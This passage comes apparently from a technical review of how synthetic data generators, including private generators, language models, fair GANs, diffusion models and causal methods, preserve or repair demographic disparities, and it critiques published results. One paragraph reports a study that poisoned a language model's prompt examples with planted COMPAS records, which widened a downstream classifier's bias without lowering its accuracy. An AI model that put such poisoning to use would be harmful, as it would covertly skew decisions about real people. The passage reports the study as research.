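A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The usual way to achieve this privacy is to add random noise, which for a simple count of any size has a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε. At ε = 0.1 this is 14, so a count of 1,000 hired men would be off by a percent or two, but a count of 10 hired women could easily come out as 0 or 25.

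The direction of the resulting error depends on the generator. Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, compared three private generators. PrivBayes, which samples from noisy tables of counts, made small classes larger, probably in part because it replaces negative counts with zero. At ε = 0.1, a true count of 2 becomes about 6 on average. PATE-GAN, a neural generator, tended to make small classes smaller. When the researchers cut one handwritten digit to a tenth of its normal frequency, PATE-GAN produced no examples of it.

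Classifiers trained on the synthetic data tended to lose more accuracy on the small classes and groups, whether the synthetic data had made them larger or smaller. Under strong privacy, PATE-GAN also sometimes created a link between group and label, even though Ganev and colleagues had given every group equal numbers of positive and negative labels. Synthetic data can therefore introduce a disparity that was absent from the original labels.

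Separate generators are less attractive under strong privacy because each estimates its counts from one group alone. At ε = 1, the AUROC loss for Black women using AIM was 1.9 points with a single generator and 2.7 with separate ones.

Privacy protection can also undo a repair. Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Deployment of Models*, relabelled COMPAS by Kamiran and Calders' massaging method. A logistic regression trained on the repaired data predicted reoffending for 49% of Black defendants and 46% of white ones. Training it instead on a synthetic copy of the repaired data, made with PrivBayes at ε = 10 (fairly weak privacy), changed these figures to 59% and 30%, which brought back the original disparity. One possible reason is that massaging leaves the link between race and prior offences in place and offsets it with a new link between race and the label.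 A generator that keeps only the strongest links may drop the offsetting one. At the same privacy setting, two neural generators slightly reversed the disparity instead.

### Asking a language model for records

A language model can write plausible rows from only a few dozen examples because it has already learned something about how age, education and income are related. In *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) gave several generators 80 real records from Adult. Classifiers trained on the output of four language models scored between 0.64 and 0.74 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, compared with 0.45 to 0.57 for four conventional generators.

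But the models also copied any skew in the examples. When Recasens and colleagues raised the share of Black people in the prompt, the share in the output rose roughly in proportion, and it rose more steeply when the prompt contained more examples. The models also copied links between sex and income, even when instructed to produce equal numbers of women and men. They even reproduced patterns that appear only in combinations of attributes, such as high incomes for Black women and white men but not for white women or Black men.

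This makes a shared pool of examples easy to manipulate. Recasens and colleagues prompted Mistral-7B with examples that included planted COMPAS records of Black defendants who had reoffended despite fairly ordinary histories, then trained a random forest on the model's output. On real records, the forest's demographic parity gap was 5 percentage points with no planted examples, 27 points when they made up 30% of the prompt, and 35 points at 60%. F1 hardly changed, so a check of predictive performance alone would have missed the attack. On a diabetes dataset, the planted examples countered the existing difference between age groups, and the gap shrank.

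Filtering the prompt helped only partly. An outlier detector removed every planted COMPAS record but also 47% of the genuine ones, and on Adult it made the prompt more skewed. Even with no planted records, a classifier trained on synthetic data from Qwen-70B, the largest model, had a gap of 34 points on COMPAS, compared with 13 for one trained on real data. All four models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so current ones may behave differently.

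*Fair and Square?* (Voria, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result from prompts that describe the columns and include almost no real data. On German Credit and two other datasets, synthetic records from prompts with one example consistently improved fairness with little loss of performance. Prompts with two examples tended to worsen both. This fits the idea that examples carry bias into the output, but a comparison of one example with two is weak evidence for a general rule.

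### Training on generated data repeatedly

Synthetic records often end up in the training data of the next generator. If each generation cut a group's share of the records by a third, as HealthGAN did with Black patients, a share that started at 9.9% would fall to about 1.2% after five generations.

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, ran such chains with images. Each generator trained on the previous generator's output, and each classifier trained on labels from the previous classifier. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the minority group eventually disappeared from the generated images, and classifier accuracy fell by 15%. In chains of classifiers alone, accuracy on two datasets of coloured digits fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations, and the differences between groups grew.

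The decline was clear only when the classifiers were tested on the original data. Measured against its predecessor's labels, each classifier appeared nearly 100% accurate, with equal error rates across groups.

Training on an even mixture of real and synthetic data slowed the decline considerably. Wyllie and colleagues also tried filling each training batch with a quota from every combination of group and label. This reduced the disparities between groups in classifier chains on three of four datasets. It failed on FairFace, a dataset with seven racial categories, because the first generator had produced too few usable faces from six of them to fill the quotas.

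Language models show a similar pattern. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) describes models trained repeatedly on synthetic biographies they had generated. Demographic disparities grew well before the usual signs of deterioration, and sometimes while the models were still improving at predicting text.

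## Training a generator to produce fair data

A fair generator replaces the whole dataset with synthetic records meant to be free of the disparity, whereas augmentation keeps the real records and adds to them. An ordinary generator should copy the real distribution as closely as it can, but Andrey and colleagues point out that a fair one is trained to learn a different distribution. Its designer has to decide whether only the labels may differ or the features as well.

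### Two networks in competition

The first fair generators were generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a record. The discriminator D looks at a record and estimates the probability that it is real. During training, D adjusts its parameters to separate real records from generated ones, then G adjusts its own so that D rates its records as more likely to be real, and so on in turn:

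$$\min_G \max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{x\,\text{real}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

For any given generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x) + p_G(x)}$$

If a certain kind of record makes up 3% of the real data but only 1% of the generated data, the optimal discriminator D* gives such a record a 0.75 probability of being real, and the generator G learns to produce more of them. Once the two distributions match, D* is 0.5 everywhere, and the generated data has the same disparity as the real data.

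Categories such as occupation are difficult to generate because G learns from how D's output responds to slight changes in a record, and an occupation cannot change slightly. One solution is an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The first compresses a record into a list of numbers, and the second, the decoder, rebuilds the record from that list. G then produces lists of this kind, and the decoder turns them into records.

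### FairGAN's second discriminator

Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2018), in *FairGAN*, give the generator a group s along with the random numbers, and it produces features and a label for a member of that group. One discriminator, D₁, sees the features, label and group, and tries to tell real records from generated ones. The other, D₂, sees only the features and label of a generated record, and tries to tell which group it belongs to. The generator tries to fool both:

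$$\min_G \max_{D_1, D_2}\ V_1(G, D_1) + \lambda\, V_2(G, D_2)$$

$$V_2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\log D_2(\hat{x},\hat{y}) \mid s=1\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 - D_2(\hat{x},\hat{y})) \mid s=0\big]$$

V₁ is the ordinary GAN objective applied to the whole record. If even the best D₂ does no better than chance, the generated features and labels have the same joint distribution in both groups. FairGAN therefore aims to make both the features and the labels fair, including combinations of features like those in the coin-flip example.

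With the best possible discriminators, the generator minimises, apart from a constant,

$$2\,\text{JSD}(\text{real},\ \text{generated}) + 2\lambda\,\text{JSD}(\text{generated women},\ \text{generated men})$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero only when two distributions are the same. If women and men differ in the real data, the two terms cannot both be zero, and the penalty weight λ sets the trade-off between fairness and resemblance to the real data. At λ = 0, FairGAN is an ordinary GAN. As Xu, Yuan and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 2, the gap in the generated labels fell considerably, while accuracy on real records fell only slightly.

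### Three ways to test a fair generator

Xu, Yuan and colleagues tested FairGAN on the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute and λ = 1. They compared it with an ordinary GAN and with a shortcut that trains a GAN on only the features and labels, then assigns each record a sex at random. The shortcut looks best when judged by its labels, which had a demographic parity gap of 0.003, compared with 0.041 for FairGAN's labels and 0.199 for the real ones.

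They then trained classifiers without the sex column and evaluated them in three ways: trained and tested on real records, trained and tested on synthetic records, and trained on synthetic but tested on real records. The table shows the results for a linear support vector machine.

| Training data | Gap on synthetic records | Accuracy on synthetic records | Gap on real records | Accuracy on real records |
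|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | – | – | 0.178 | 84.7% |
| Ordinary GAN | 0.134 | 82.8% | 0.171 | 83.6% |
| Shortcut (random sexes) | 0.002 | 81.6% | 0.158 | 83.4% |
| FairGAN | 0.037 | 82.5% | 0.046 | 82.2% |

Only the test on real records shows how fair a classifier will be in use, because it will make decisions about real people. With the shortcut, the sex column is unrelated to everything else in the record, so any classifier will select the "women" and "men" in that data at nearly the same rate. But the features and labels still follow the old pattern. In the career-break example, a classifier trained on such data would still learn "no break, hire" and select a quarter of the real women and half of the real men.

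FairGAN did much better on real records, but its results varied between generated datasets. Over five datasets, the standard deviation of the gap was 0.042, almost as large as the average, so some datasets probably left about half of the original disparity. With a decision tree, the average gap was 0.075, compared with 0.155 for a tree trained on real data.

FairGAN also does not guarantee that every classifier will have a small gap. Its small gaps were found in classifiers trained in the ordinary way to predict income. When Xu, Yuan and colleagues used a linear support vector machine to predict sex from the features, the balanced error rate was 0.154 on the real data and 0.386 on FairGAN's. By the formula for the largest possible gap, some classifier can still have a gap of at least 1 − 2 × 0.386, or 23 percentage points, on the generated records. On real applicants, whose features are unaltered,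 the gap can be at least 69 points.

### TabFairGAN's penalty on the labels

Rajabi and Garibay (2021), in *TabFairGAN*, train the generator against a single opponent, which they consider more stable than using two or three. This opponent, a critic C, gives each record a score instead of a probability. Because training limits how steeply the score can change, the difference between the average scores of real and generated records estimates the Wasserstein distance between their distributions.

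Training has two phases. In the first, which took 170 passes through the data on Adult, the generator only learns to imitate. In the second, which took 30, its loss gains a penalty:

$$-\mathbb{E}[C(\hat{x},\hat{y},\hat{s})] + \lambda_f\big(\Pr(\hat{y}=1\mid \hat{s}=1) - \Pr(\hat{y}=1\mid \hat{s}=0)\big)$$

The part in brackets is the demographic parity gap in the generated labels. It doesn't involve the features, so TabFairGAN makes only the labels fair. The features may shift somewhat during the second phase, but nothing pushes them to become independent of the group. On Adult, the gap in the labels fell from 0.195 to 0.009, but a decision tree trained on the generated data still had a gap of 0.082 on real records.

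### How a heavy penalty can leave only one label

TabFairGAN's penalty keeps falling after the gap has reached zero, because a gap in the other direction counts as negative. With a small λ_f, the critic term in the generator's loss should stop the generator near parity, but with a larger λ_f it can overshoot. *FairFinGAN* (Le Quy, Nguyen Tuan and colleagues, 2026) tested TabFairGAN on Adult with race as the protected attribute. The gap was 0.104 in the real labels and −0.753 in the generated ones, so at least three-quarters of the disadvantaged group's synthetic records had the positive label. The group is a small part of Adult, so changing nearly all of its labels probably added little to the critic term.

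Penalising the absolute value of the gap removes the incentive to overshoot, but the gap is also zero when everyone has the same label. In the KDD Census, a US dataset, 9.5% of men and 2.3% of women have a high income. Massaging would close this gap by changing about 3.6% of the labels. Making every label negative would also close it, and would change only 5.8%. If λ is large enough for the penalty to dominate the loss, the extra label changes hardly matter, and a constant output is very easy for a network to learn. A classifier trained on the result would reject everyone, with a gap of zero and an accuracy of 94%, but an AUROC of only 0.5.

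In FairFinGAN, Le Quy and colleagues train a neural network on the real data, apply it to the generated records, and penalise the absolute gap between groups in its predictions. Another version penalises the predictions' departure from equalised odds. Neither penalty directly constrains the generated labels, and on the Adult dataset with race as the protected attribute, the gap in those labels reached −0.653.

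Several of the zero gaps in the FairFinGAN results belong to classifiers that gave everyone the same answer. On German Credit, a logistic regression trained on FairFinGAN's data had a gap of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5. One trained on data from CTGAN, which has no fairness penalty, had the same scores, so unbalanced labels alone can produce this result. A classifier that accepts everyone is right 70% of the time on the real German Credit data, but these two had accuracies of 73.5% and 81.3%, which suggests that the test records were synthetic.

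### Resampling labels in the leaves of a tree

*TABFAIRGDT* (Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues, 2025) presents a generator that builds on CART and uses decision trees instead of neural networks. It fills in one column at a time with values drawn from the trees' leaves, or final branches. It generates the features first, then the group, and finally the label, which depends only on the features.

Fairness enters only at the last step. For each leaf of the label's tree, the method works out how the demographic parity gap and the accuracy would change if it reversed the leaf's prediction. It then selects the leaves that reduce the gap most for each unit of accuracy lost, until the tree's gap would be zero. In the selected leaves, it replaces the probability p of a positive label with

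$$p' = (1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda\,(1-p)$$

A leaf with p = 0.8 gets 0.62 at λ = 0.3 and 0.2 at λ = 1. (The paper's own example gives 0 for λ = 1, which does not follow from its formula.)

Like TabFairGAN, this method makes only the labels fair, but a classifier can learn them without the sex column because everyone in a leaf gets the same probability. Massaging, by contrast, may promote a woman and demote a man whose features are identical. The career-break example shows how many errors the method can cause. The tree has two leaves, "no break" and "break", and reversing either would close the gap. Reversing the first causes 40 errors, compared with 60 for the second, so the method reverses the first. At λ = 1, every synthetic applicant is then rejected. At λ = 0.5, half of those without a break are hired, which halves the gap but leaves the disparate impact ratio at 0.5. A tree with more leaves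 would allow smaller changes.

Panagiotou and colleagues compared TabFairGDT with five other methods on six datasets. They set every adjustable method to its strongest fairness setting, trained a boosted-tree classifier on the synthetic records and tested it on real ones. The protected attribute was sex in every dataset except Bank, where it was marital status. The Bank data record whether customers of a Portuguese bank opened a deposit account. The table includes two of the other methods, TabFairGAN and TabularARGN. TabularARGN is a commercial neural generator that also works column by column and adjusts only the label. Each cell gives the AUROC and then the demographic parity gap.

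| Dataset | Real data | TabFairGDT | TabularARGN | TabFairGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.926 / 0.178 | 0.906 / 0.078 | 0.901 / 0.071 | 0.830 / 0.043 |
| Dutch census | 0.896 / 0.188 | 0.873 / 0.062 | 0.887 / 0.144 | 0.883 / 0.163 |
| Bank | 0.931 / 0.038 | 0.919 / 0.025 | 0.911 / 0.019 | 0.716 / 0.071 |
| KDD Census | 0.948 / 0.046 | 0.935 / 0.020 | 0.934 / 0.035 | 0.827 / 0.181 |
| ACSIncome, Utah | 0.889 / 0.196 | 0.870 / 0.128 | 0.874 / 0.136 | 0.840 / 0.086 |
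| ACSIncome, Alabama | 0.857 / 0.111 | 0.844 / 0.066 | 0.838 / 0.038 | 0.822 / 0.025 |

On average, TabFairGDT reduced the gap by 48% and the AUROC by less than 2%. Its results were the most consistent, while TabFairGAN widened the gap on two datasets. TabFairGDT took about a second to produce 10,000 records with ten features, compared with 72 seconds for TabFairGAN. But TabularARGN left a smaller gap on three of the six datasets, and TabFairGDT left about two-thirds of the original gap in the Utah data. The results don't include ratios between the groups' rates, which matter especially for the KDD Census, where women's rate of high income is a quarter of men's but the gap in the labels is seven percentage points.

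Two of the other methods failed on some datasets. PreFair, which relies on a causal graph (a diagram of which variables directly influence which others), reduced AUROC almost to the level of random guessing on Bank. CuTS, a neural generator that users can fine-tune for fairness, produced Dutch census records that taught the classifier nothing. Its AUROC was exactly 0.500 in all three splits of the data. This could have happened because the generator produced only one label, but other faults could have the same effect.

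The comparison also showed a practical problem with making the features fair. The Adult dataset has a column for a person's relationship within the household, with values such as "husband" and "wife". The neural generators all produced some male wives and female husbands. TabFairGDT produced none because it assigns sex to match the other features, but any classifier can therefore still infer a person's sex from "wife". A generator that fully achieved FairGAN's aim would have to make wives equally common among women and men, and in medical data it would have to do the same for pregnancy.

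### Diffusion models

Most recent work on generators uses diffusion models instead of GANs. A diffusion model adds noise to real records in many small steps until only noise is left, and trains a network to predict the noise at each step. To generate a record, it starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. It can steer the result towards a condition c, such as "woman" or "hired", by exaggerating the difference that the condition makes:

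$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z) + w\,\big(\epsilon(z, c) - \epsilon(z)\big)$$

Here ε(z) is the predicted noise without the condition, ε(z, c) is the prediction with it, and w is the strength of the guidance.

*Balanced Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) guides the model with both the label and the protected attribute. The method, which later work calls FairTabDDPM, draws labels at their frequency in the real data and, independently, draws each group equally often. For the firm, 100 synthetic records would contain about 50 women and 50 men, with about 20 hired in each group. Choosing the labels in advance protects against output in which every record has the same label, provided that the generated records match the chosen labels.

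This makes the label independent of the group, but it doesn't make the features independent of the group. If the model exactly copied the features of hired women, rejected women, hired men and rejected men, the data would be equivalent to reweighed data with equal group sizes. The career-break rule would remain here too.

*FairDiffuseVQVAE* (Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani, 2026) presents a newer diffusion generator with no fairness penalty. An autoencoder first learns to compress each record into eight entries from a learned codebook and to rebuild the record from them. To generate a record, the method picks random entries, decodes them into a rough draft, and refines the draft with a diffusion model that also takes the group as input. The only fairness step is to draw women and men equally often, which the paper describes as enforcing demographic parity by construction.

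Equal group sizes, the target also used in augmentation, leave each group's hiring rate unchanged, and so the ratio between the rates too. Stronger guidance would not obviously help either, since it pushes each group's records towards whatever distinguishes that group. The experiments used w = 1, which does not exaggerate those differences.

The measured ratios improved, however. The table gives the disparate impact ratio on real records, followed by the AUROC. The protected attribute is age in the Bank data and sex in the other two datasets.

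| Training data | Adult | Bank | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.309 / 0.928 | 0.402 / 0.936 | 0.675 / 0.810 |
| TabFairGAN | 0.554 / 0.881 | 0.338 / 0.863 | 0.448 / 0.705 |
| FairTabDDPM | 0.543 / 0.893 | – / 0.914 | – / 0.734 |
| FairDiffuseVQVAE | 0.533 / 0.826 | 0.687 / 0.689 | 0.885 / 0.609 |

On Adult, the new method was no fairer than the two older ones and clearly less accurate. Its ratios were better on Bank and COMPAS, but its AUROC there was much closer to the 0.5 of random guessing. A classifier that ranks people almost at random will tend to select groups at similar rates, so these better ratios may largely reflect lost information. Nagesh and colleagues also chose the better of two classifiers separately for each measure, so the ratio and the AUROC in a cell may come from different classifiers. The results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.24 for the ratio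 on Bank over three runs.

The paper reports an average ratio 47% higher than FairTabDDPM's, but this figure is unreliable. Its FairTabDDPM ratios on Bank and COMPAS, which the table above omits, are identical to those of TabDDPM, an ordinary diffusion generator. The AUROCs it lists for FairTabDDPM on those datasets are also TabDDPM's, not the ones Yang and colleagues published, so somebody probably copied the wrong row.

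On COMPAS, the smallest of the three datasets, FairDiffuseVQVAE also partly memorised its training data. About 81% of its synthetic records were closer to a real training record than to any record in the test set; the ideal is 50%. This is a serious drawback for an organisation that wants to publish synthetic records instead of real ones to protect people's privacy.

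## Causal repair and causal generators

FairGAN and TabFairGAN are designed to remove differences between the sexes, whatever their cause. Causal methods let a publisher remove some of the routes by which sex affects a decision and keep others.

### The Berkeley admissions case

In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44.3% of the men who applied to its graduate school and 34.6% of the women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.78, just below the four-fifths threshold, and the difference was too large to be plausibly due to chance. But women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most of their applicants. Within departments, there was a slight bias in favour of women.

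In a causal graph, arrows represent these direct influences, with one from sex to department and another from department to admission. *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) adds a hypothetical second path, in which sex influences applicants' hobbies and departments favour certain hobbies. Demographic parity rules out both paths, even though someone might object to the second but accept the first, because applicants chose their own departments.

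Demographic parity can also hide discrimination. In another of their examples, department A admits 80% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, while department B does the reverse. If 80% of the women apply to A and 80% of the men apply to B, the college admits 32% of each sex, so the demographic parity gap is zero.

### Interventional, justifiable and counterfactual fairness

Causal definitions of fairness are based on what would happen if somebody changed a variable. The notation do(X = x) means setting X to x for everyone and deleting the arrows that lead into X, leaving the rest of the causal graph unchanged. This is different from looking at people who happen to have X = x. Applicants to a mathematics department may be unusually fond of chess, but assigning random applicants to the department would not make them fonder of chess.

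Let A be the protected attribute, Ŷ the decision and K any set of other variables. Interventional fairness requires

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid do(A=0),\, do(K=k)) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid do(A=1),\, do(K=k))$$

for every choice of K and every value k. In other words, changing people's sex must not change the admission rate, whatever else is held fixed. This forbids even the path through department, so Salimi and colleagues also define justifiable fairness. The user names a set R of admissible variables, through which the protected attribute may influence the decision, and the equation has to hold only when K includes all of R. A decision is justifiably fair if every directed path from sex to the decision passes through an admissible variable. With department as the only admissible variable, the Berkeley path is allowed and the path through hobbies is not.

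Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, concerns particular people. It asks whether an applicant with features x would have received the same decision if they had belonged to the other group:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow 0}=1 \mid X=x, A=0) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow 1}=1 \mid X=x, A=0)$$

Here Ŷ with the subscript A←1 is the decision the person would receive if we changed their group and everything that depends on it, including their features. Nobody can observe the same applicant as both a woman and a man, so estimating this quantity requires assumptions that data cannot fully test.

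Interventional fairness can also hold when every decision depends on a protected attribute. Suppose an admissions office secretly tosses a coin for each applicant, admitting only men on heads and only women on tails. Every decision depends on the applicant's sex, but men and women each have a 50% chance of admission. Salimi and colleagues point out that a process like this satisfies interventional fairness, and that the counterfactual formula doesn't rule it out either.

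### Capuchin's repair

Capuchin changes a dataset until a classifier trained on it should be justifiably fair. The user doesn't need to draw a causal graph, only to sort the features into admissible ones, R, and inadmissible ones, N. The method then makes the label Y independent of the protected attribute and the inadmissible features among people with the same admissible features:

$$Y \perp (A, N) \mid R$$

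Salimi and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient for justifiable fairness, provided that the classifier predicts the label's probabilities well.

The simplest version, independent coupling, takes each combination of admissible values separately and multiplies the overall label rate by the number of people of each type. With no features at all, this gives the same totals as Kamiran and Calders' reweighing. The difference is that Capuchin can also break the link between the label and a proxy. In the career-break example, where reweighing had no effect, the firm could declare career breaks inadmissible. Capuchin would then give every type of applicant the overall hiring rate of 40%:

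| Applicants | Hired in the original records | Hired after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 women without a break | 10 | 4 |
| 30 women with a break | 0 | 12 |
| 30 men without a break | 30 | 12 |
| 30 men with a break | 0 | 12 |

A classifier can no longer learn the rule "no break, hire", and the records contain no other features for it to learn from. If the firm instead declares career breaks admissible, the original records already meet the condition, so Capuchin changes nothing and the disparate impact ratio stays at 0.5.

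As a side effect of this classification, every feature that the user leaves off the admissible list loses its influence on the label, even if it has nothing to do with sex. A university that listed only department would make admission within each department independent of applicants' qualifications.

Independent coupling can change more records than necessary, so Capuchin offers two other versions. One of them, matrix factorisation, starts from a table of counts for each combination of admissible values, with types of people in the rows and labels in the columns. Independence holds exactly when all the rows are proportional, meaning the table has rank one as a matrix. The method searches for the rank-one table closest to the original.

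The other version turns the repair into a logic puzzle, known as weighted MaxSAT. Each record that the repaired data could contain gets a true-or-false variable, t, for whether to include it. Suppose the records for one department include an admitted man (t₁) and a rejected woman (t₂). Independence then requires a rejected man (t₃) as well, which gives the rule

$$\neg t_1 \vee \neg t_2 \vee t_3$$

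Rules of this kind are mandatory. The optional rules are to keep each original record and to add no new ones. A MaxSAT solver satisfies all the mandatory rules and as many of the optional ones as it can, so it inserts and deletes few records. Numbering duplicate records lets the method account for how common each type of record is.

A repair can do harm even when it makes few changes. Suppose a department admitted three men and two women and rejected two men. Deleting the two rejected men makes admission independent of sex, because everyone left was admitted, and no repair needs fewer changes. When few people share the same admissible features, a repair can delete every record in that group with one of the labels.

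### Capuchin's results

Salimi and colleagues tested Capuchin on Adult and COMPAS with three kinds of classifier. On Adult, they treated marital status as inadmissible and features such as occupation, education, age and working hours as admissible. They measured discrimination with an odds ratio, which compares women's and men's odds of a positive prediction among people with similar admissible features.

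Every version reduced this disparity with every classifier. A partial MaxSAT repair, which passed only a small fraction of the mandatory rules to the solver, removed almost half of it and lowered accuracy by only 1%. Deleting sex and marital status had a similar effect on fairness but lowered accuracy much more. Salimi and colleagues attribute their advantage to enforcing independence only approximately, so some of the extra accuracy probably comes from information that a complete repair would have removed.

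On COMPAS, they tried to remove only the direct influence of race, and treated age, prior convictions and charge severity as admissible. The matrix and coupling versions did better there than MaxSAT, whose problems become very large when many people share the same admissible values. They also compared the COMPAS tool's scores with whether defendants reoffended, and found that, after controlling for prior convictions and charge severity, the tool overstated the odds of reoffending by a factor of nearly two.

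They then compared Capuchin with the repairs by Feldman and colleagues and by Calmon and colleagues. On COMPAS, both older methods brought the groups' overall rates closer together but widened the disparity among people with similar records, though not always significantly. Capuchin was also usually more accurate. But they repaired only the training data, and the two older methods require the same repair for new applicants' data, so the comparison probably understates how well those methods can work.

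### DECAF's separate generators

A causal generator cuts the unwanted paths while it produces synthetic data. In *DECAF* (2021), van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues train a separate small network for each variable. Each network receives only the variables with arrows into its own, known as its parents, and some random noise:

$$\hat{X}_i = G_i(\text{parents of } X_i,\ Z_i)$$

DECAF's networks run in causal order. For the Berkeley admissions data, DECAF would generate sex first, then department, then admission. The networks train together as an ordinary GAN, so they learn to reproduce the real data, including its disparities.

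DECAF makes the repair after training. To cut the arrow from sex to admission, it gives the admission network a substitute value for sex, usually drawn at random from the whole population. The synthetic applicant's record keeps the original value. No network needs retraining, so a publisher can produce several datasets from one model, each with different arrows cut.

Which arrows to cut depends on the definition of fairness:

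- Fairness through unawareness means that a classifier doesn't use the protected attribute directly. DECAF cuts any arrow between the attribute and the label. If both point to the same third variable, it cuts one of those arrows too, because a classifier could otherwise use the attribute to interpret that variable.
- For demographic parity, DECAF cuts every link between the label and a variable that is associated with the protected attribute.
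- Conditional fairness requires independence among people with the same values of some explanatory variables R, which play the role of Capuchin's admissible ones. DECAF keeps the label's links with R, and with any variable that is independent of the protected attribute given R.

In the career-break example, cutting only the arrow from sex to hiring changes nothing, because the firm never used sex directly. Also cutting the arrow from career breaks to hiring gives every synthetic applicant a 40% chance of being hired, as Capuchin does.

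DECAF does not change the features, so a user can still infer sex from "wife" and discriminate on purpose. Its guarantee covers only the most accurate classifier that could be trained on the synthetic labels, whereas a certificate covers every classifier. DECAF also cannot enforce equal opportunity, which depends more directly on the trained classifier.

### DECAF on the Adult dataset

Van Breugel and colleagues generated synthetic versions of Adult, trained a neural network on each and tested it on 2,000 real records. Abroshan, Elliott and Khalili later ran a similar test with logistic regression in *Imposing Fairness Constraints in Synthetic Data Generation* (2024). The table gives the demographic parity gap, then the AUROC.

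| Training data | Arrows into income that DECAF cuts | Original test | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | – | 0.180 / 0.807 | 0.187 / 0.885 |
| DECAF, no cuts | None | 0.198 / 0.781 | 0.347 / 0.802 |
| DECAF, unawareness | Sex | 0.054 / 0.765 | 0.294 / 0.801 |
| DECAF, conditional | Sex, marital status, relationship | 0.039 / 0.769 | 0.039 / 0.745 |
| DECAF, parity | These three, plus education, occupation, type of employer and working hours | 0.001 / 0.672 | 0.011 / 0.687 |

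Full parity almost eliminated the gap in both tests, but it also removed most of the information that predicts income. The conditional version kept much more of the AUROC and left a gap of only 0.039. The unawareness result did not hold up in the later test, where the gap was larger than in the real data, partly because DECAF had exaggerated the disparity before making any cuts.

In the original test, van Breugel and colleagues also tried the simpler alternative of deleting the sex column before training DECAF. The gap was 0.044 and the AUROC 0.769, statistically indistinguishable from the results of the conditional version, so the test doesn't show that the extra cuts helped. Kamiran and Calders had found almost no benefit from deleting sex on the same dataset, so the small gap after deletion may come from information that the generator lost.

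Abroshan and colleagues also tested their own generator, which needs no causal graph. For demographic parity, training penalises the generator when a second network can predict the synthetic labels from the protected attribute. One setting reached an AUROC of 0.833, higher than any version of DECAF, and a gap of 0.022, close to the best. But switching each person's recorded sex while keeping all other features the same moved the classifier's average prediction by 15 percentage points. The classifier was apparently using sex to offset the features that favour men, so a user would need to know each applicant's sex.

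### When the labels are known to be wrong

The test labels in Adult contain the same disparity as the training data, so any repair is likely to look inaccurate. To avoid this problem, van Breugel and colleagues added a known bias to a small dataset of credit applications by randomly changing some of one ethnic group's approvals to refusals. They then trained generators on the altered data and tested classifiers against the original decisions.

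Without cuts, the classifier's AUROC for the disadvantaged group was 0.713, and the gap was 0.511. Cutting the direct arrow from ethnicity to approval raised the AUROC to 0.877 and reduced the gap to 0.099. The parity version did about as well on AUROC and left a gap of only 0.011. Removing the disparity therefore made the classifier more accurate, because the disparity consisted of errors. Deleting the ethnicity column from other generators' training data left gaps of between 0.20 and 0.41. (The results for FairGAN are inconsistent: the text and plots describe it as removing bias about as well as DECAF, but a table gives it a gap of 0.510.)

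DECAF's output also depends on the substitute value. The firm in the earlier example rejected half of its qualified women at random. If DECAF draws each substitute sex at random from the applicant pool, which is 40% female, it treats 40% of qualified applicants as women and rejects half of them, so a fifth of the qualified people of each sex are rejected. If it treats everyone as a man, all qualified applicants are hired. In the credit test, both choices removed the bias, but random substitution made the synthetic data less faithful to the original decisions. A fixed value is better only if the publisher knows that the errors all went against one group.

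### Later causal generators

In later tests, DECAF's main weakness has been the quality of the data it generates. Alattal, Draghi and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models*, ran it 150 times on each of two datasets, one on heart attacks and one on diabetes. In the sample datasets they plotted, DECAF produced no records for two of the six ethnic groups in the heart data or for one of the four in the diabetes data. A random forest trained on its diabetes records had an AUROC of 0.512 on real patients, compared with 0.951 for one trained on real records and 0.947 for one trained on records from BayesBoost, a generator based on probability tables.

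The researchers removed no arrows from the causal graph, because ethnicity can matter for diagnosis, so the results don't test DECAF's fairness repairs. They also used default settings, and two other neural generators did as badly as DECAF on the diabetes data. Still, a publisher can't repair disparities for a group that the generator leaves out.

The cuts do not depend on DECAF's own networks. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, applied them to nine generators in 2,520 runs. Some were GANs and some were diffusion models with a separate network for each variable. The others sample from noisy tables of counts for pairs of columns. These generators have no arrows to cut, so the method stops them from measuring any pair that would complete a forbidden path. PreFair had already done this for one such generator.

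The table shows the gap and AUROC of random forests on real people's records. It leaves out runs in which the classifier had learned little even without cuts.

| Dataset and generators | No cuts | Conditional | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, count tables | 0.210 / 0.794 | 0.125 / 0.737 | 0.103 / 0.640 |
| Adult, GANs | 0.164 / 0.770 | 0.036 / 0.612 | 0.018 / 0.535 |
| Adult, diffusion | 0.159 / 0.805 | 0.039 / 0.622 | 0.025 / 0.493 |
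| COMPAS, count tables | 0.234 / 0.662 | 0.178 / 0.644 | 0.168 / 0.626 |
| COMPAS, GANs | 0.254 / 0.653 | 0.219 / 0.620 | 0.160 / 0.554 |
| COMPAS, diffusion | 0.218 / 0.647 | 0.159 / 0.601 | 0.137 / 0.515 |

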